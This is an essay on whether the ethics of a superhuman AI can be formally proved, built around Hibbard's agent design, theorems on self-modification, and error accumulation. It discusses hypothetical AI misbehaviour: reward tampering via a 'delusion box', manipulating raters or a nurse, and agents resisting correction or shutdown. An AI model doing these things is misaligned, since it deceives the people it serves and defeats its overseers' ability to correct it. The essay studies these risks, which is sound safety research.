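# Can the ethics of a superhuman AI agent be proved? Design complexity, errors and the limits of formal verification

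## What it means to prove that a program behaves well

In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to prove that a program or circuit does what its designers specified. Chip makers rely on it because faults in silicon are expensive to fix after sale. Since the early 2000s, a small group of AI researchers has argued over whether the same methods could prove that a superhuman AI, one that outperforms people across most intellectual tasks, would behave ethically. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox asked for systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain" while they improve themselves. Bill Hibbard answered in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that any adequate design would be complex, would probably contain errors, and might never allow such a proof.

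A proof about a program consists of a model, a specification and a derivation. The model is a mathematical description of the program and whatever it interacts with, at a level of detail the engineer chooses. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. The derivation shows that the model meets the specification. In a formal proof, every step of the derivation follows a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A proof that has passed such a check is called machine-checked. Verification means showing, by formal proof or exhaustive analysis, that the system as modelled meets its specification. An ethical property is a specification meant to capture right treatment of people, such as "never deceives its user".

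### A dispenser and its proof

Take an invented machine that dispenses a painkiller at the bedside. Planning software, about which the proof will assume nothing, proposes a dose *p* in milligrams. The patient's record holds a safe dose *L*, or holds nothing. Three lines of logic then fix the dose *c* that the machine commands:

```
if L is missing:     c = 0
else if p <= L:      c = p
else:                c = L
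```

The property to prove is that the program never commands more than the recorded safe dose. The exact requirement is that *c* ≤ *L* whenever the record holds a dose, and *c* = 0 whenever it doesn't. The model has three assumptions: *p* and *L* are whole numbers, zero or above; the three lines run as written; and nothing alters *L* between the comparison and the command.

- Suppose *L* is missing. The first line applies and *c* = 0, as the specification requires.
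- Suppose *L* is present and *p* ≤ *L*. Then *c* = *p*, so *c* ≤ *L*.
- Suppose *L* is present and *p* > *L*. Then *c* = *L*, and every whole number is at most itself, so *c* ≤ *L*.

For any whole numbers *p* and *L*, either *p* ≤ *L* or *p* > *L*, so the three cases cover every possibility and the proof is complete. It holds for every dose the planner could propose.

However, the proof covers only the program's commands and establishes nothing about the patient. The record may contain someone else's dose. The pump may deliver twice what the machine commands, or the patient may have taken the same drug at home that morning. The property itself is also too weak, because a program can satisfy it by commanding the full safe dose every minute, or by always commanding zero and leaving the patient in pain.

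The model can also fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose the programmer stores doses in standard floating-point arithmetic, which includes a special value, "not a number", for the results of meaningless calculations. A corrupted record might contain this value. Every "less than or equal" comparison with it is false, even *L* ≤ *L* when *L* has that value, so the program reaches its last line and sends "not a number" to the pump. The derivation above is still valid, but its premise about whole numbers is false for this machine.

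### Tests, exhaustive search and deduction

Let *p* and *L* each be a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 1,000. With the missing record as one more possibility, that makes 1,001 × 1,002 = 1,003,002 different inputs. If a single combination triggers a fault, a tester who tries a thousand inputs at random will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. A proof covers every input, within its model. But a tester can run the real machine with its real pump, and so can find faults in things that nobody thought to model. A test with a corrupted record would have caught the "not a number" problem.

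A computer can try every input to a program if there are only a million of them. Model checking refines that idea. A program explores every state that a finite model can reach, and either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. Engineers like model checking because it takes little ingenuity once the model exists, and because they can replay and debug a failing sequence. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with a thousand possible values each have 10^30 combinations, and although model checkers can treat many states at once, they still can't handle large systems.

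Theorem proving works by deduction from axioms and can cover infinitely many cases. Usually a person supplies the main ideas and a computer checks the steps. The hole in the dispenser's specification gives an example. Let *D* be the most a patient may receive in a day and *T* the total that the machine has commanded so far today. Suppose the logic is changed so that, when the record holds a safe dose, the machine commands the smallest of *p*, *L* and *D* − *T*. We can prove by induction that *T* never exceeds *D*. The day starts with *T* = 0, so *T* ≤ *D* holds at the start. If it holds before a command, the command is at most *D* − *T*, so the new total is at most *T* + (*D* − *T*) = *D*. It therefore holds after any number of commands. The proof is short because it uses the right invariant, which is the engineers' term for a statement, here *T* ≤ *D*, that remains true from step to step.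 In a large program, finding the invariants can be most of the labour.

Hibbard's plans for an agent that improves its own program use both deduction and sampling. He reasons that because the agent and its surroundings are finite, whether an improvement is correct is decidable, meaning that some algorithm could settle every such question given unlimited computing power. A real agent has limited power and may never find the deduction, so he would also let it test the new algorithm on samples of inputs and accept it at a pre-set level of probability.

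### Behaviour and goals

The dispenser's proof does not depend on how the planner works. This is a strength when the planner is crude, because the guarantee holds however bad the proposals are. But a planner with a wider range of actions, including sending messages to the ward staff, could persuade a nurse to raise *L* in the record. The patient would then get a larger dose, even though the theorem would still be true.

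Yampolskiy and Fox raised a more general version of this worry. They wrote that a self-improving system cannot be made safe by rules or constraints on its behaviour, because a superintelligent agent can probably outwit any constraint that people impose. In their view, the agent must start with safe and stable goals, and these must survive thousands of generations of redesign. They therefore wanted a proof about the agent's goals.

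Such a statement needs a mathematical object that has goals, and the usual one is an agent that observes, acts and maximises a utility function. In Hibbard's version the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, and the list of everything exchanged so far is the history *h*. The agent has an environment model, written ρ(*o* | *ha*), which gives the probability of observing *o* if it takes action *a* after history *h*. Its utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Two equations, applied in alternation like the moves in a chess game, turn these into a value for every possible action:

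*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · (the largest *v*(*ha*) over all actions *a*)

*v*(*ha*) = the sum, over all observations *o*, of ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest *v*(*ha*).

Suppose the dispenser's planner has this form, looks only one step ahead, and assigns a utility of 1 if the patient is comfortable, 0.4 if the patient is still in pain and 0 if breathing slows dangerously. According to its environment model, 10 milligrams brings comfort with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves pain, so the expected utility is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The model gives 20 milligrams a 0.9 chance of comfort and a 0.1 chance of dangerously slowed breathing, so the expected utility is 0.9 and the planner proposes 20. If the true chance of slowed breathing in this patient is 0.3, the larger dose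 has an expected utility of only 0.7 and the planner has chosen badly. Its goal was fine, and a proof that its utility function never changes would have been correct. A theorem about goals therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct by itself, just as the theorem about commands didn't guarantee the patient's safety.

Proving that an agent will keep its goals also does not prove that those goals are good. In his blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked for a design that would keep its initial goals as it revised itself and became incomprehensible to its makers. He preferred not to call this the problem of "provably Friendly AI", and used "provably steadfast" in his title instead. The word is useful because an agent with a badly chosen utility function will stay bad if it is steadfast.

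### Who asked for proofs, and who doubted them

"Friendly AI" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. According to Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), by 2006 he was discussing designs whose friendliness one could prove, either mathematically or by very tight verbal argument. Goertzel and Pitt reject this position.

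Yampolskiy and Fox cited Hugo de Garis (2005), Shane Legg (2006) and Goertzel (2011) together for the view that the problem has no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct, but their doubts differ considerably. According to Goertzel and Pitt's summary, de Garis thought the odds that a vastly superhuman mind would care about people were vanishingly small, much as people care little for the animals they exploit. If he was right, friendliness could not be proved because it would not be true. Legg's doubt was mathematical. His paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) holds that Gödel's incompleteness results limit what anyone can establish about intelligent systems in general. He had also sketched a proof that provably Friendly AI is impossible, but a decade later the blogger Artir reported in *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* that the sketch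 had not been solid.

Goertzel's disagreement was partly about policy. He had been director of research at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In October 2010 he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea" in a post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He defined the idea as the belief that pressing on toward advanced general AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would probably end the human race, and complained that he could find no clear argument for it and had to construct one himself. He also pointed out that a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, as the dispenser example shows, so "provably" safe might mean only safe given assumptions that some responsible party finds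 reasonable.

By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt were saying that guaranteed friendliness "is not achievable", though they would "love to be proven wrong". A proof would need large advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have not produced. It would probably also need a formal description of the physical environment, for which physics has no complete theory. They instead recommended ways to make friendliness more likely.

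The other camp was also divided. By January 2013 Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, had warned with Kaj Sotala in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that a friendliness proof might be wrong, and that the working system would contain compromises the proof did not cover. Fox preferred a 40 per cent chance of achieving a method that is 40 per cent safe, which multiplies to 16 per cent, to a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety.

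Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments, is the best short case for wanting something like proof. If each self-modification has an independent chance *q* of warping the agent's goals, the goals survive *N* modifications with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. Over a billion modifications, that probability is effectively zero if *q* is one in a million, and only about 37 per cent if *q* is one in a billion. A method that looks 40 per cent safe may therefore be nearly certain to fail, so the designer has to find techniques that remove the independent risk at each step. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risks are independent. A mistake in the original statement of the goals is a single risk that the agent copies forward, and no amount of care over later modifications will remove it.

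Yampolskiy and Fox demand less than their reputation suggests. "Ideally", they wrote, every generation of a self-improving system would produce a verifiable proof of its own safety and of the safety of any upgrade, for outsiders to examine. But they called research on general AI unethical only when it proceeds "without careful safety design in advance", which is a weaker condition than proof. They proposed review boards like those in medicine, which would leave narrow work such as spellchecking alone and restrict general AI with measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban. They also conceded that the state of the art "leaves us unable to prove goal preservation formally". Ten years later, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) renewed the demand for proof without these qualifications in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that the only way to guarantee the safety of general AI is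 to build it so that it provably satisfies human-specified requirements.

Hibbard read Yampolskiy and Fox's paper as a warning against building above-human-level AI without a provably safe design, and he agreed with them that the mathematical difficulties were imposing. In his book, he sets out a detailed design of his own and calls the prospects of proving it ethical "very low".

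## A complex ethical agent design and why its author doubted it could be proved

Hibbard reached that estimate after three chapters of repairs to his own design, and each repair made it more complicated. He begins with the problem that an agent can't treat people well unless it knows what they value. He thinks only a powerful learner could find that out, but that such a learner is dangerous before it does. To avoid this circularity, he separates learning from acting.

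### An agent that learns and an agent that acts

The first agent only builds an environment model. It takes a long record *h* of what people and things did, and searches for the program *q* that best explains it, which is the one with the highest value of

P(*h* | *q*) · φ(*q*)

P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce that record, and φ(*q*) is a prior weight that favours short programs. The agent only reports the program it finds. However, it would learn little about the effects of an AI's actions from a record in which no AI ever acts. Hibbard therefore adds many surrogate agents that talk to people while the learning agent watches. Each surrogate talks to one person and never to another surrogate, so none can form a picture of society as a whole.

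In Proposition 7.1, a small result about this stage, he proves that the agent will report its model accurately and take no other action. The record is complete before the agent starts optimising, so nothing it reports can improve its score. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. The proof takes only one paragraph because the agent does very little.

The second agent uses the model to act. In Hibbard's final version, it operates in two stages. In the first, the designers force it to try self-improvements, random choices and self-protection, and expose it to damage, so that it learns how these affect the value it achieves. It may choose its own actions only in the second stage.

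### Eight components and what each adds to a proof

At the end of chapter 8 Hibbard lists eight components of the finished proposal. Several of them repair failures in earlier ones.

The list starts with a model-based utility function, which he introduced to prevent self-delusion. Suppose the designers of the bedside dispenser score its planner by the reading on a pain monitor. The planner could get a perfect score by unplugging the monitor. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had formalised this problem as a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would use the box. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. In one example in his book, an agent earns utility by guessing a hidden variable. It guesses correctly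 99 per cent of the time if it keeps watching its environment and 50 per cent if it uses the box, so it keeps watching. But the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. They can only supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to its model. A proof has to show that the agent will match the description to the right person and condition.

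Next, the design bases the utility function on human values. This is meant to prevent harmful actions that would help with almost any goal, such as taking people's resources or deceiving them. Hibbard thinks such actions are too numerous and subtle to ban one by one. Instead, the agent uses its model of each person to rate a possible future between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. If the models are accurate, the simulated people will give low ratings to futures in which the agent robs or deceives them. The proof must now show that every simulated person is accurate, including in their opinions of futures that no real person has considered.

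An agent that maximises ratings can also change the raters. Hibbard illustrates this with an AI that operates on a man's brain so that he will approve of whatever it does. The third component is a utility function that takes three histories as arguments. The first is the record from which the agent learned its model, the second fixes the moment at which people's values count, and the third is the future to be rated. If people as they are today do the rating, the agent gains nothing by altering the people of tomorrow. But today's people have never seen the future they must rate, so the agent connects two copies of its model, letting a simulated person from today explore a simulation of that future and give it a numerical rating. Hibbard concedes that exploring a simulation is less accurate than living in that future, though he expects most people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one.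 A proof would have to establish that the simulated visit reveals what matters, for example whether a population that looks healthy and cheerful is living in fear.

The fourth component changes how the agent combines the ratings. With a plain average, a future that two people rate 0.9 and 0.1 is as good as one they both rate 0.5. The philosopher John Rawls objected to average utilitarianism on behalf of the worst off, and the simplest version of his alternative is to maximise the lowest rating. Hibbard rejects that version, partly because no action could improve the score while one person remained inconsolable. As a compromise, he passes each rating through a function *f* that rises ever more slowly before averaging the results. With *f*(*x*) = log₂(1 + *x*), the unequal future scores 0.53 and the equal one 0.58. People who die count as zero and stay in the average, since otherwise the agent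 could raise its score by letting the dissatisfied die. Mathematics can't determine which *f* is right, so a proof could show only that the agent follows the one its designers chose.

The design so far assumes an agent that can compute its equations exactly, which a real agent can't do. A real agent also can't simulate how much better it would do with a faster computer, because the simulation would need the faster computer. The fifth component, self-modelling, avoids the need for this simulation. The agent reviews its own record, calculates the value that followed each past action, and learns to predict value from action. Hibbard compares this with chess, where a program's rating rises with its search depth regularly enough to predict the strength of a deeper-searching program before anyone builds it.

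Self-modelling is also meant to remove a conflict in the earlier design. The designers want the agent to update its utility function as its model improves and as people change, but an agent that maximises its current function may calculate that the update is a loss and delete it. Hibbard argues that an agent has less reason to delete the update if it has learned the whole updating procedure from experience. However, self-modelling makes a proof much harder. A mathematician can reason directly from the equations for *v*(*h*) and *v*(*ha*), but when the values come from a learned predictor, the proof has to show that the predictor is accurate.

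The change also brings back the problem of altered raters, because the agent now learns from ratings that change as people change. The sixth component is a filter against this. For each past action, the agent compares how people just before the action would rate the events that followed with how people afterwards would rate them. If the later ratings are higher, the agent records the action's value as zero. Hibbard offers three versions of the test, which require that the later ratings are never higher, are not higher on average, or do not show a rising trend. He leaves the choice to the designers. Suppose a new school teaches its pupils to love learning, and they come to rate a world full of libraries more highly than they would have before. The strictest version gives the school a value of zero, although Hibbard expects better education to improve human values. The averaging version can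 be too lax. If the later ratings differ from the earlier ones by −0.3, then +0.1, then +0.1, the average is below zero and the action passes, even though people ended up easier to please. A proof needs an exact definition of improper influence, and none of the three versions is obviously the right one.

The seventh component lets the agent act at random, in case a rival is predicting it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a fixed rule will lose every round to an opponent with enough computing power to learn the rule, but a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time. A proof must then assume that the agent has a source of randomness no rival can read. The random action also causes a technical difficulty, because the utility function is undefined for histories that contain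 the random action itself.

The last component is verification logic, a set of built-in routines with which the agent can check that a faster algorithm or a borrowed computer behaves as the agent's program requires. These routines allow the agent to improve itself within its existing program, and so reduce its motive to rewrite the program. The program doesn't force the agent to run them, because Hibbard worries that a compulsory check could conflict with maximising utility and so give the agent a reason to remove it. He leaves the agent to learn from experience that unreliable resources lead to low values. A proof would have to show that it learns this before an unreliable resource does serious harm.

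### A theorem about self-modification

The book does contain a theorem about whether a self-improving agent will keep its goals. Hibbard considers an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and a policy, which is a rule for making all its later choices. It picks the pair with the highest expected discounted utility according to its present utility function, and changes policy only if the change is a strict improvement. Under Proposition 8.1, such an agent will never choose to modify itself, so it also keeps its utility function.

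The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some history, a new policy is worth strictly more than the old one. Then it must also be worth strictly more after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation the old policy would choose the best available pair, and the new policy's choice is one of those available. The new policy therefore can't be worth more, which contradicts the supposition.

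Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, pointed out that this result shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Other optimal policies may not be safe, because an agent that broke ties differently might modify itself with no apparent loss of utility. They proved a stronger theorem for what they call realistic agents, which foresee how a modification will change their later choices and judge those choices by their current utility function. If such an agent starts with any optimal policy, it makes only harmless modifications. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility permanently to 1. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because a successor that received the same utility for any move would win fewer games.

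"Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to stop learning. Self-modelling was supposed to remove this conflict, so a stronger theorem of the same kind would not have given Hibbard what he needed. He wanted the agent to preserve its design intention, his term for what the designers mean it to do, while its utility function evolved. He wrote part of that intention, respecting people's changing values without manipulating them, into a single fixed utility function. Proposition 8.1 applies to an idealised agent that uses this function, but not to the agent he finally proposes, which breaks all four of the assumptions he identifies in the proof.

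| What the proof assumes | How the final design breaks it | Mitigation that Hibbard offers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises expected utility exactly. | A limited record and limited computing power force it to approximate. | The designers estimate its errors, and let it act only once these are below a threshold they set in advance. |
| The agent evaluates an action by applying its own policy, step after step, to everything that follows. | The self-modelling agent predicts value from past experience. | In theory it still chooses the action with the highest expected value. DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games suggests that learned predictions can be accurate in practice. |
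| The agent and the world affect each other only through actions and observations. | The world can alter the computer on which the agent runs. | The designers put substantial resources into defending the agent. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that any physical agent is safe from this. |
| The agent never chooses at random. | The design includes a random action. | The agent uses it only when it calculates that a random choice has the highest expected value. |

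The random action looks like the least serious of these, since the agent evaluates it like any other option. The Atari comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a game supplies a true score at every moment, while this agent would have to learn from scores that simulated people gave to simulated worlds. Hibbard asks whether the self-model will value actions correctly, and says the best answer is "probably approximately accurate". It might converge on the truth with unlimited experience, but he says this has no practical significance because the universe has far too many possible states for any agent to sample.

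### What approximation does to the theorem

A constructed example shows how small errors in estimating value could lead an agent to change its utility function. Let the discount γ be 0.95, so that the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that keeping its utility function is worth 10.0 to the agent and changing it in a particular way is worth 9.8. An exact maximiser keeps the function. But if each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, the agent may rate keeping the function at 9.7 and changing it at 10.1, and so make the change. Proposition 8.1 doesn't rule this out, because its proof compares true values rather than estimates.

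If the two errors are independent and every size of error is equally likely, the agent will choose wrongly about 22 per cent of the time. A capable agent will also think of more than one way to change itself. With twenty possible changes, each worth 9.8 and each with its own independent error, it will adopt one of them about 62 per cent of the time, because it picks the option with the highest estimate.

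The threshold on errors helps. If the designers wait until every error is below 0.1, the agent will rate keeping the function above 9.9 and every one of these changes below 9.9, and it will choose correctly. But a change worth 9.95 would require errors below 0.025, and for any threshold above zero there could be a change so close in value to keeping the function that the agent might choose wrongly. Choosing a change worth 9.95 loses little in a single decision, and an agent whose estimates err by at most ε never loses more than 2ε by choosing the option it rates highest. But the altered agent makes the next decision, with errors of its own and a slightly different utility function.

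In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied how such errors build up in agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have values slightly different from human ones, model the environment inaccurately or discount the future wrongly. They showed that the ability to self-modify, which is harmless to a perfectly rational agent, can make the performance of these agents deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. Hibbard says his agent would have an inaccurate model and would sometimes choose a worse action. His first mitigation therefore has to keep errors small when the agent starts to act and keep them from accumulating afterwards, but he has not proved that they won't accumulate.

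### From one design to all designs

Hibbard doesn't set his argument out as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Simple designs fail, so an agent that is both superhuman and ethical will probably be complex.
2. A complex design is likely to contain errors.
3. Real agents have limited resources, so they only approximate the maximisation that the theorems assume.
4. An agent's knowledge of the world is uncertain, because its environment model is always an approximation. What anyone can establish about its treatment of people therefore holds with some probability at best.
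5. So the prospects of proving that the agent is ethical are "very low".

He draws this conclusion about his own proposal. At the start of chapter 9, he makes the broader claim that it may be impossible ever to prove ethical properties of AI systems above human level. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

The weaker claim, that nobody is likely to prove this design ethical, doesn't depend on premise 1, because the design is complex whether or not a simpler one would have worked. The claim depends on the other premises only as they apply to this design, and the broken assumptions of Proposition 8.1 are good evidence for premise 3. Premise 2 probably adds the least support. If an error makes the design unethical, no proof exists, but a failed attempt at one might expose the error, and the designers could correct it. Limited resources and uncertain knowledge would remain after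 every correction.

The stronger claim needs premise 1 to hold for all possible designs, including those nobody has thought of. Hibbard supports the premise from experience, some of it his own. In 2001 he proposed an AI that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. He later realised that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. This is a fair reason to distrust simple proposals, but it is far from showing that every adequate design must be complex.

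The stronger claim also requires that no useful proof can allow for approximation and uncertainty. He doesn't state this premise, but it seems to me the crux.

A mathematician can prove that the probability of failure is below some bound, given stated assumptions about the errors. Hibbard recommends estimating the probability that an agent violates its design intention and finding ways to reduce it. He presents this as an alternative to proof, but deriving such a bound would still be a proof, though of a weaker statement.

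### Agents that act only on proof

Another way to avoid premise 3 would be to give up maximisation. Some researchers have studied agents that must prove something about certain steps before taking them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches to a new program only when it has proved that the switch will increase its expected utility. Hibbard regards it as a utility maximiser with an added proof requirement. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described agents with no utility function. Such an agent's goal is a logical statement, and it acts, or builds a successor, only if it can prove that doing so implies the goal.

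Hibbard thinks these agents fare no better, and calls their logical certainty "an illusion". Any proof about the environment assumes prior probabilities and that nothing has corrupted the agent's memory. Theorems of pure mathematics don't depend on these assumptions, but how an agent treats people is a fact about its environment. The agent's goals may also be impossible to satisfy if they include an absolute ban on harm, as he argues in the case of Asimov's laws. If the designers soften the ban to "minimise the number of people harmed", the agent has to optimise again, which a real agent can only do approximately.

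He also believes that an agent that insists on certainty would be too inefficient to behave intelligently. In his account, AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Such an agent would also be brittle, because it would have no basis for choosing when it found no proof, whereas a maximiser can rank its options even with poor information.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into a problem, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, with how an agent can trust its successor's reasoning. Hibbard thinks that agents in a finite universe can avoid this problem by using a logic that covers only finitely many objects, so the theorems play no part in his pessimism.

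These objections are strong against an agent that must reach every decision by proof, but much weaker against a proof that people write about an agent that works statistically. For instance, the dispenser's proof would hold even if the planner were a neural network. Such a proof still depends on a model of the world, so premise 4 applies to it, but the objection that logical agents are inefficient does not.

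### A design built for proof

One author's trouble with his own design is also weak evidence about designs in general. Hibbard added his components to prevent bad behaviour, and considered proof once most of them were in place. An engineer who wanted a proof would start from the property to be proved and leave out anything the proof couldn't cover.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this approach to corrigibility, a narrower property than ethics. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and a bounded reward for its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-ranked function can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible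 in one round of a game in which a person may switch it off. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties, even when each function is learned with a mean-squared error of ε and the planner falls short of the best plan by ε.

Separated weights matter because they let a designer make the gap between right and wrong choices much larger than the typical error. In the earlier example, keeping the utility function beat changing it by only 0.2, so errors could reverse the choice. Suppose instead that the weights make obeying a shutdown request worth 6 more than ignoring it. The agent can then choose wrongly only if at least one of its two estimates is off by 3 or more. If the mean-squared error is 0.09 (a typical error of 0.3), each estimate is that far off in at most 0.09/3² = 1 per cent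 of cases, so the agent chooses wrongly in at most 2 per cent. This simplified calculation is not Nayebi's proof, but it shows how a guarantee can hold even when the agent's estimates are inexact.

Nayebi's theorem is therefore evidence against the unstated premise, because it proves something useful about an agent that has several parts, learns them imperfectly and plans imperfectly. The theorem is weaker evidence against the claim that nobody will ever prove a superhuman agent ethical. It doesn't establish that the function called "truthfulness" measures truthfulness, or that the errors will stay within ε in situations unlike those the agent learned from. And an agent that reliably defers to the person at the off switch may still treat everyone else badly if that person wants it to.

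## Design complexity, errors, and errors in proofs

Hibbard thought that a complex design would probably contain errors. Yampolskiy and Fox had already made a stronger claim. They argued that practical intelligence has to be complex, because a mind can handle the huge number of possibilities in a hard problem only by using many subsystems, each optimised for a particular challenge. They also said that the number of errors in a design grows "proportionately or perhaps even exponentially" with its complexity, so that a complex system cannot verify itself, and that a single bug would negate any guarantee of safety. They cited no measurements of how fast errors grow. The rate matters because engineers can often handle proportional growth by assigning more people to check the design, but they can't keep up with exponential growth for long.

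### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the eight components of Hibbard's final design has a 95 per cent chance of being free of serious errors, independently of the others. All eight are then sound with probability 0.95^8, or about 0.66. But two components can each be sound and still fail together, as Hibbard found when self-modelling brought back the problem of altered raters. Eight components form 28 pairs. If each pair has a 99 per cent chance of working together, all of them do so with probability 0.99^28, or about 0.75. The probability that the whole design is sound is the product of these two figures, or about 0.5.

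These numbers are invented, but they show how errors grow with the number of components. Eight components have an expected 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 errors, and their pairs add 28 × 0.01 = 0.28. Sixteen components have an expected 0.8 errors, and their 120 pairs add 1.2. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly triples the expected number of errors, from 0.68 to 2, and cuts the chance of a sound design from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. This growth is faster than proportional but much slower than exponential. It would be exponential if every combination of components, of any size, could have its own error, since sixteen components have more than 65,000 combinations. Engineers try to avoid this by letting each component communicate with only a few others. If Hibbard's eight components formed a chain, in which each affected only the next, they would have seven interactions instead of 28, and the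 chance of a sound design would be 62 per cent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. One team usually designs all the components, often from one view of what people value, and if that view is wrong, several components will be wrong at once. Shared errors make a completely sound design more likely, as long as each component still has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, because the errors are concentrated in fewer of the possible designs. If the eight components always succeeded or failed together, all of them would be sound with probability 0.95. The probability can't fall below 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.60, however the errors are related, so 0.66 was already close to the worst case for the components alone. Shared errors are hard to find, though, because a reviewer who has the same wrong view will approve them all.

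The arithmetic also leaves out correction. If reviewing and testing remove nine errors in ten, each component is sound with probability 0.995 and each pair with probability 0.999, and the chance that the whole design is sound rises from 50 per cent to 93. The original figure describes a first draft. Attempting a proof is another way to correct that draft, and a successful proof rules out every error that would violate the specification, however unlikely a sound design looked beforehand.

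A bug defeats a theorem only if it is in something the theorem depends on, so it's also not quite right that a single bug negates any guarantee. Bugs in the bedside dispenser's planner, for example, would leave its proof intact. The complexity that matters is therefore that of whatever the proof has to cover. This helps with a narrow property such as a dose limit, but it would help much less with Hibbard's agent, whose treatment of people depends on nearly everything in it.

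### Long proofs

A proof about a complex design will be long, so one might expect errors to accumulate in the proof as well. Yudkowsky answered this worry in a 2005 mailing list message, which Luke Muehlhauser reproduced in a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky conceded that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. But people can choose the lemmas, the intermediate results that lead to the theorem, and a machine can then verify the whole argument. He claimed that if the axioms are consistent, "a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as" one of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He did not claim the result would be certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

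Each rule of a formal proof, applied to true lines, gives another true line. So if the axioms are true and every step follows a rule, every line is true by induction, however long the proof is. Errors can still come from the axioms, the checking program or the computer that runs it, but these are the same for every step. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the checking program has a fault that would let a bad proof through. That chance is about the same for a long proof as for a short one.

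A person who checks a proof by hand can miss an error at any step. If the chance of this is one in a thousand per step, the probability of checking every step correctly is about 0.99 for a ten-step proof, but only 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, for a proof of ten thousand steps.

Yudkowsky's claim needs two qualifications. First, a long proof tends to use more of the checker's features than a short one, so it is somewhat more likely to run into an obscure fault. Designers limit this danger by putting all the rules of inference into a small core program that people can inspect closely. Second, and more importantly, consistent axioms can still be false of the system they are meant to describe, as the assumption of whole-number doses was in the dispenser's case. A proof about a larger system will usually need more assumptions of this kind, about more devices and more people. Its reliability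 falls with the number of assumptions rather than the number of steps, so complexity can make a proof less reliable even when a machine checks every line.

The evidence about errors in proofs that only people have read is mostly anecdotal. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many of the anecdotes. According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Ralph Boas said while editing *Mathematical Reviews* that most of the new results in the papers were true, but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. When German mathematicians prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many mistakes that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. She worked for three years and repaired everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

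In these stories, the proofs are often wrong, but the theorems are usually true. Mathematicians seem to have good instincts about what is worth trying to prove. Software is different because a program's first version almost never meets its specification, even when its programmers believe it does.

### Wrong specifications and wrong proofs

Muehlhauser agreed that proofs give more confidence than people could otherwise have, but said they never give certainty, because the specification may leave out something people care about or the proof itself may contain a mistake. He took his examples from cryptography, where attackers have a strong motive to find either kind of flaw.

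In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his encryption system could also factor a large number. Mathematicians believe that factoring such numbers is infeasible, though nobody has proved it. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

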